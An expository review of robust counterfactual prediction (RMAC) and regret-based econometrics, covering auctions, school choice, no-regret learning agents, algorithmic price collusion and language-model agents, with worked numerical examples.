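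Structural estimation would give a single forecast in both cases. When several types fit an action equally well, the standard procedure picks one arbitrarily, and the output doesn't show that it did. RMAC reveals this ambiguity by choosing types according to the counterfactual question. With no reserve, a pessimistic run sets the unknown values to 0, while with a reserve of 0.9 it leaves them arbitrary because they cannot affect revenue.

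### School choice

The school-choice experiment compares two ways of assigning students to schools. Under the Boston mechanism, students submit ranked lists, and as many as possible get their first choice, then as many as possible of the rest get their second choice, and so on. Under random serial dictatorship, students go in random order and each gets their favourite school among those left. Students never gain by misreporting their preferences under random serial dictatorship, but they can under the Boston mechanism, because a student who lists a popular school first and fails to get in may find that their second choice is also full.

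Peysakhovich and colleagues simulated three students and three schools, A, B and C. Every student values A at 5, B at 4 and C at 0. In the Boston equilibrium, some students list B first, because a good chance of getting B is worth more than a gamble on A that might end in C.

The equilibrium can be worked out by hand. Let p be the probability that each student lists B first. The payoffs depend on what the other two do:

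| The other two students | List A first | List B first |
|---|---|---|
| Both list A first | 3 | 4 |
| One lists each | 2.5 | 2 |
| Both list B first | 5 | 3 |

Students will mix the two lists only if both give the same average payoff. Weighting the rows by (1 − p)², 2p(1 − p) and p² gives 3p − 1 = 0, so one-third of students list B first.

An analyst who sees only the lists cannot tell why a third of the students list B first. If all the students prefer A, that third is being strategic, and switching to random serial dictatorship would make everyone honest, raising the share of truthful lists by 33 percentage points. If that third really prefers B, everyone was already honest and the gain is zero. Listing B first would also be the best choice for those students, since it earns them 3.67 on average, compared with 2.67 for listing A first. Peysakhovich and colleagues also report a minimum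 gain of 0%, but their maximum is 26%, not the 33 points calculated here.

The switch also affects welfare differently under the two explanations. If all the students have the same preferences, every assignment is worth 9 in total, so welfare doesn't change. If a third of them prefer B, average welfare falls from 9.67 to 9.44, because under random serial dictatorship a student who prefers A sometimes gets B before one who prefers B has had a turn. Predictions in the other direction, from random serial dictatorship to Boston, have much tighter bounds because honest lists reveal students' preferences.

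One of the paper's NeurIPS referees objected in a published review that this experiment does not need epsilon. Both explanations are exact equilibria, so the range of 0% to 26% exists even when epsilon is zero. RFP still needs a small positive epsilon to find both ends of the range, but only because it chooses at random among equally good replies when epsilon is zero. The referee suggested moving school choice to the appendix and the reserve-price test to the main text, but the published version keeps school choice in the main text.

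### Social choice

In the third experiment, 11 people together choose a point between 0 and 1, and each loses the square of the distance between that point and their ideal. Peysakhovich and colleagues compare three rules and ask how far the inferred ideal points could shift left or right. One rule takes the mean of the reports, which encourages exaggeration. If the others' reports average 0.5, everyone with an ideal point below about 0.45 reports 0 and everyone with one above about 0.55 reports 1, so the reports give little information about people's ideal points.

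Honesty is optimal under the other two rules, but the inferences they support differ in robustness. Under the median rule, a false report matters only if it changes the middle value, so people with extreme views can misreport and lose almost nothing. The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) rule chooses the mean and charges each person for the effect of their report on everyone else, so every false report lowers the reporter's payoff. By hand calculation, a report off by Δ lowers it by Δ²/11.

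### The missing test with faulty participants

None of these experiments includes people who make mistakes. When the referee asked for such a test, Peysakhovich, Kroer and Lerer offered the school-choice experiment. But strategic and truthful students in that experiment both have zero regret, so neither group makes mistakes that an analyst could translate into an epsilon.

A small version of the test can be done by hand with the cautious bidders from the earlier example. An analyst who assumes risk neutrality infers values that are a third too high and forecasts revenue of 0.44 from a second-price auction with no reserve, when the true figure is 0.33. Bounds with an epsilon of 0.042, the largest regret of any of these bidders, must contain the true revenue, provided the analyst allows values above 1. By the same approximation as before, the lower bound falls to 0.33 when epsilon is only about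 0.0014, because small changes to every bidder's value and bid add up to a large change in revenue. At 0.042, the lower bound is about 0.05, so an analyst who chose epsilon to be sure of covering the error would learn very little about revenue.

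## When the participants are learning algorithms

RMAC assumes that participants are close to equilibrium, and Peysakhovich and colleagues justify this partly by learning. People or programs that repeatedly play a game against changing opponents may adjust until nobody can gain by switching strategy. The 2019 experiments included no learning agents, so they did not test this idea. RFP resembles a learning process, but the analyst uses it to calculate the bounds, not to model the participants.

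Peysakhovich, Kroer and Lerer call it "a natural extension" to replace equilibrium with no-regret learning, which many bidding and pricing programs use. The April 2019 version ends with a suggestion about designing artificial agents, which often have to predict how others will respond to their actions and learn whether a partner is trying to cooperate or compete. Lerer and Peysakhovich had worked on that problem in 2017, but the RMAC paper leaves it for future work.

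### Low regret on average

A learning algorithm chooses an action in each round and then observes its payoff. Its regret after many rounds is the average payoff of the best single action in hindsight, minus the average payoff it received. A no-regret algorithm guarantees that its regret shrinks towards zero, whatever the opponents do.

An algorithm that always chooses the action with the best record so far does not achieve this. If two actions alternate so that one pays 1 while the other pays 0, the algorithm can pick the wrong one every time and earn nothing, while either action alone would have earned 0.5 on average. *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) reviews methods that avoid this problem by randomising. One of them, exponential weights, gives higher probability to actions that would have earned more in the past. With k actions and payoffs between 0 and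 1, its average regret after n rounds is at most 2√(ln k / n).

With ten possible bids, that guarantee falls to 0.01 after about 92,000 rounds. An algorithm that sees only the payoff of its own bid must also experiment with other bids, and a standard guarantee for this case takes about 1.6 million rounds to fall to 0.01. In the first-price example, predicted revenue already ranged from about 0.05 to 0.61 with an epsilon of 0.01.

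These guarantees cover a whole run of play, whereas RMAC limits the regret of each logged action. Suppose a learner values the ad slot at 0.6 and faces rival bids spread evenly between 0 and 0.5. It bids 0.3 in 99 rounds out of 100 and tries a bid of zero in the other. The zero bid forgoes 0.18, but average regret is 0.0018. With epsilon at 0.005, RMAC would treat the zero bid as a separate data-player and infer a value of at most 0.1.

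RMAC also assumes that participants act independently, given their types. Learners respond to each other's past moves, so their actions can stay correlated. Their average play approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium, a joint distribution over all players' actions in which no player would do better, on average, by committing in advance to one fixed action. Every Nash equilibrium meets this condition, but so do many patterns of play that never converge.

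Hartline gives the example of a version of rock-paper-scissors in which a win scores 1, a loss scores −1 and a tie scores −6 for each player. If the players take turns switching to the best reply, they cycle through the six untied outcomes forever, and each averages zero. Any fixed move would have tied a third of the time and averaged −2, so neither player has any regret.

An analyst who pools these moves will see rock, paper and scissors equally often, as in the game's only Nash equilibrium. In that equilibrium, however, the players randomise independently, so they tie a third of the time and average −2. The true average is 0, but raising epsilon does not lift RMAC's upper bound on the average payoff above −2, because if both players draw independently from the same pool of moves, they tie at least a third of the time whatever the pool contains.

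### Which values fit a sequence of bids

Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2015), in *Econometrics for Learning Agents*, showed how to infer a bidder's value without assuming equilibrium. They assume instead that the value stays fixed throughout a sequence of auctions and that the bidder's average regret is small. They then look for every pair of value and regret that is consistent with the whole sequence.

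Each alternative bid rules out some pairs. Let v be the value of a win and r the average regret. For a fixed alternative bid z, let Δx(z) be the bidder's actual share of wins minus the share that z would have won, and let Δp(z) be the actual average payment minus the payment under z. The regret must be at least as large as the gain from switching to z, so

v·Δx(z) − Δp(z) ≥ −r.

Δx and Δp are known from the log, so this is a straight-line boundary in v and r. Together, the boundaries for each alternative bid define a convex region, which Nekipelov and colleagues call the rationalizable set.

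Suppose a bidder enters four second-price auctions in which the highest rival bids are $2, $4, $6 and $8. The bidder bids $5, $3, $7 and $5, wins the first and third auctions, and pays $8 in total. The alternatives give these limits:

| Fixed bid | Auctions won | Total paid | Average regret is at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 0 | $0 | (8 − 2v)/4 |
| $3 | 1 | $2 | (6 − v)/4 |
| $5 | 2 | $6 | 0.50 |
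| $7 | 3 | $12 | (v − 4)/4 |
| $9 | 4 | $20 | (2v − 12)/4 |

Bidding $5 every time would have won as many auctions for $2 less in total, so the average regret is at least 50 cents whatever the item is worth. An average regret of exactly 50 cents is consistent with any value from $4 to $6. If the analyst allows an average regret of $1, the value can be anywhere from $2 to $8.

RMAC assigns each bid in the same log its own type, so values of $5, $3, $7 and $5 can explain the four bids with no regret. The sequence method requires one value to explain all four, so the analyst can calculate a minimum regret from the data, whereas in RMAC the analyst chooses epsilon. The analyst still needs some judgement with the sequence method, because the bidder's true regret may be above the minimum. The method also requires a record of which bids came from the same bidder, and it fails if that bidder's value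 changes between auctions.

Nekipelov and colleagues applied the method to search-advertising auctions at Microsoft and estimated that advertisers commonly bid as much as 40% below their value. The minimum regret was tiny for part of each advertiser's account but well above zero for a larger part. They took the higher regret as a sign that the advertiser was still learning.

Counterfactual prediction requires both estimating participants' values and predicting how they will respond to a change. *Response Prediction for Low-Regret Agents* (Alaei, Badanidiyuru and colleagues, 2019) addresses the second task at Google, where experiments typically change 1% of auctions or fewer, too few for an advertiser to notice and respond. In the paper's model, an advertiser repeatedly chooses among k options whose costs everyone can see but whose average rewards the platform cannot. The algorithm keeps every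 set of rewards consistent with the past choices and an assumed limit on regret. When costs change, it predicts the option that is best under the largest share of those sets.

They prove that if the advertiser's total regret over T rounds is at most f(T), the total regret of the predicted choices grows no faster than k⁴(f(T) + 1) log T. The predicted choices may therefore differ from the actual ones, but they would be nearly as good for the advertiser. However, the model takes costs as given, so a platform that changes its auction format would also need to predict how rival bids, and therefore costs, will change. RMAC uses equilibrium to handle that part of the problem.

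### Tests on people with known values

Advertisers' true values are unknown, so the Microsoft data could not show whether the estimates were right. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Regret-Based Econometrics*, Nisan and Noti (2018) used a laboratory experiment in which they had assigned the values. In groups of five, 120 people competed for ad positions in 1,500 auctions over 25 minutes, with values between 21 and 45 coins per click. Half played under VCG payments, which make honest bidding optimal. The rest played a generalised second-price auction, which is common in search advertising but does not always make honest bidding optimal.

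The players never settled into an equilibrium, and they changed their bids more often as time went on. Even so, assuming minimum regret worked about as well as assuming equilibrium. Under VCG payments, the typical error was 23.4% of the true value with either method. In the generalised second-price auction, it was 25.5% with minimum regret, compared with 28.9% and 30.6% for two equilibrium methods. Minimum regret's advantage was statistically significant only over the method with 30.6% error.

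Regret varied greatly between players. In the second half of the session, those with the highest value lost less than 6% of what the best fixed bid would have earned, while those with the lowest value lost more than half. Low-value players kept overbidding, apparently because they disliked losing auctions, so every method tended to overestimate their values. The difference persisted in coins but was smaller than in percentages, since low-value players had less to lose. An RMAC analyst who set epsilon by watching the high-value players would make it too small for the others.

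Nisan and Noti (2018) refined this method in *A "Quantal Regret" Method for Structural Econometrics in Repeated Games* by averaging all the candidate values, giving exponentially less weight to those with higher regret. This cut the root-mean-square error from 8.02 coins to 5.09 in the generalised second-price auctions, and from 6.26 to 4.22 under VCG payments.

The gain comes from the shape of the regret curve. In one of the two-player games they also studied, the hidden payoff was 10. Regret was lowest at 13, but it rose steeply above 13 and only gently below. Payoffs below 13 were therefore nearly as plausible as 13 itself, and the weighted average came to 10.2. RMAC does not weight payoffs in this way.

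### Sellers of used phones

Lomys and Magnolfi (2024), in *Estimation of Games under No Regret*, extended the approach from auctions to games in general. They assume that for each level of a seller's cost, average regret falls to zero in the long run. They prove that this happens exactly when average play approaches the set of Bayes coarse correlated equilibria, which are coarse correlated equilibria for players with hidden information. Emory University (2026) lists a seminar on this work for April 2026.

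Lomys and Magnolfi applied the method to Swappa, an online marketplace for used smartphones. They collected 259,102 daily observations from 4,980 sellers in the second half of 2023 and estimated costs for the two largest. To compare different phones, they measured each price against the price of the same model at Decluttr, a reseller. They estimated how the chance of a sale depended on price, then found the cost distributions under which the sellers' prices would have had low enough regret.

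The two sellers' average markups were between $21 and $51 per device, on phones that sold for about $506 on average. For a popular iPhone 13 model, the markups ranged from $29 to $69, compared with $82 to $136 at Gazelle, which buys phones and resells them itself. The Gazelle figure depends on the assumption that shipping and refurbishing add 10% to 30% to the purchase price.

Lomys and Magnolfi do not observe whether the sellers used pricing algorithms. They know only that sellers of this size are the most likely to use them. Their main estimates also treat rivals' prices as random draws from a fixed distribution, which removes most of the strategic interaction. The study shows that the method gives plausible numbers on real data, but it cannot show how accurate they are because the true costs are unknown.

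They derive their allowance for regret from the guarantees of learning algorithms, so it shrinks as the log grows, unlike RMAC's epsilon. But these guarantees are very conservative. In a simulated market where the standard deviation of costs was 1, values as high as 9.30 were still possible after half a million observations, and four million narrowed the range to 0.83 to 1.61. In a separate run of 100,000 rounds, the algorithms' actual regret was about a hundredth of the allowance.

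Lomys and Magnolfi's approach also suggests how to carry out the extension that Peysakhovich and colleagues proposed. The conditions for a Bayes coarse correlated equilibrium are linear in the probabilities of joint outcomes. With finite lists of types and actions, an analyst can therefore find the lowest and highest revenue with a linear program, which computers solve quickly, whereas computing exact RMAC bounds is NP-hard. Lomys and Magnolfi note that counterfactual bounds can be computed this way but do not compute them for Swappa. The program grows rapidly with the number of participants. With epsilon at zero, its revenue range is at least as wide as the one from Bayesian Nash equilibrium, because it admits every such equilibrium and other outcomes as well.

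They think the no-regret assumption suits decentralised markets with many sellers, but they regard collusion between algorithms as a major concern where only a few firms compete.

### Algorithms that sustain high prices

Much of the research on algorithmic collusion uses Q-learning, in which a program keeps updating its estimate of the long-run payoff of each action in each situation. Hartline describes simulations by Calvano and colleagues (2020) in which the situation included the previous round's prices. The programs learned to respond to price cuts by cutting their own prices. This kept prices above the competitive level, although nobody had programmed them to collude. Fish and colleagues (2024) found similar behaviour in pricing agents built from large language models.

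Such sellers have high regret by the usual measure, which holds rivals' prices fixed and so counts every missed chance to undercut them as a loss. An analyst who assumes low regret will look for another explanation of the high prices, such as high costs.

Suppose each of two sellers has a unit cost of 1 and sells 10 − 2p + q units, where p is its own price and q is its rival's. The competitive equilibrium price is 4, but the sellers' combined profit is highest at 5.5. An analyst who sees prices of 5.5 and assumes equilibrium will infer a cost of 3.25. At the true cost, each seller could have earned 2.53 more by undercutting its rival, so RMAC includes the true cost only if epsilon is at least 2.53, or 12.5% of each seller's profit. A platform that chose a smaller epsilon would get bounds based entirely on costs that are too high.

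High prices can also arise without retaliation. Hartline reports that Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2024) compared Q-learning programs that had no memory of past prices. Those that received information on what every possible price would have earned reached competitive prices, while those that received only their own results ended up with higher ones. The payoffs were the same, so RMAC would give the same bounds for both. A designer deciding what information to show sellers therefore cannot rely on RMAC to predict the effect. A log from the old rules may also contain no collusion even if the new rules make it easier, for example by publishing rivals' prices.

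Hartline and coauthors have proposed a way for regulators to detect uncompetitive pricing from data alone. It uses swap regret, which measures how much more a seller could have earned by consistently replacing each price it charged with another. The test treats sellers with low swap regret as competitive. Detecting half as much regret takes about four times as much data. If costs are unknown, the test can pass sellers whose high prices would be competitive at higher costs, as in the example above. Independent evidence about costs would help both a regulator and an analyst using RMAC.

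### Learners that an opponent can exploit

Low regret does not protect a learner from an opponent that plans ahead. Hartline explains this with a game in which a leader chooses Up or Down and a learner chooses Left, Middle or Right. The learner's payoffs are:

| Leader's action | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | slightly above 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Down | −1 | 1 | 0 |

The leader plays Up for the first half of the game, and the learner settles on Left. The leader then switches to Down. Left's total payoff, which was only slightly ahead, soon falls below Right's, and the learner moves to Right, which gives the leader 2 per round. Middle would now be better for the learner, but it did so badly in the first half that its total takes the whole second half to catch up. The leader averages about 1 per round, while committing to a fixed strategy would get it at most 0. The learner finishes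 with almost no regret, because no single action would have done noticeably better over the whole game.

A seller can use the same kind of tactic against a buyer's algorithm. Braverman and colleagues (2018), whose result Hartline summarises, showed that a seller who varies its offers over time can take the buyer's entire surplus. If the buyer's value is uniform between 0 and 1, the best fixed price is 0.5, which earns 0.25 per round, while the full surplus is 0.5. RMAC predicts behaviour under one fixed set of rules, so a forecast for the fixed price would not apply to this strategy. If a platform has been changing its reserve prices in response to bidders' algorithms, its past revenue may be higher than any fixed rule could earn.

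Algorithms with low swap regret resist this manipulation when players have no hidden information, because they evaluate each action using only the rounds in which they played it. In the example, such an algorithm would switch from Right to Middle almost at once. Games with hidden information, including most auctions, require stronger guarantees than low swap regret.

### Language-model agents

Many of the newest agents choose actions by reasoning in text, without following a rule designed to limit regret. In *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, Kang (2026) describes the earlier evidence as mixed: off-the-shelf models often departed from equilibrium, and small changes in wording could alter their play.

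Kang proves that such agents will eventually play close to a Nash equilibrium if they update their beliefs about opponents from past play and their initial beliefs give some weight to how the opponents really behave. The proof excludes some games, including rock-paper-scissors. Agents that only predict the opponent's next move and respond to it approach an equilibrium of the single round. Agents that also plan ahead can reach equilibria of the repeated game, in which the prospect of future rewards or retaliation supports cooperation.

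Kang tested this with Qwen 3.5-27B, a small open model, playing against copies of itself in five repeated games, and reports that the results matched the theory. The difference matters for RMAC because it measures regret one round at a time. Suppose each agent in a prisoner's dilemma gets 3 for mutual cooperation and 5 for betraying a cooperator. Agents that respond only to the next move will betray each other and have no single-round regret. Agents that plan ahead may cooperate, with a regret of 2 in every round. Changing the prompt could therefore make an epsilon estimated from old logs far too small, even if the model and the payoffs stayed the same.
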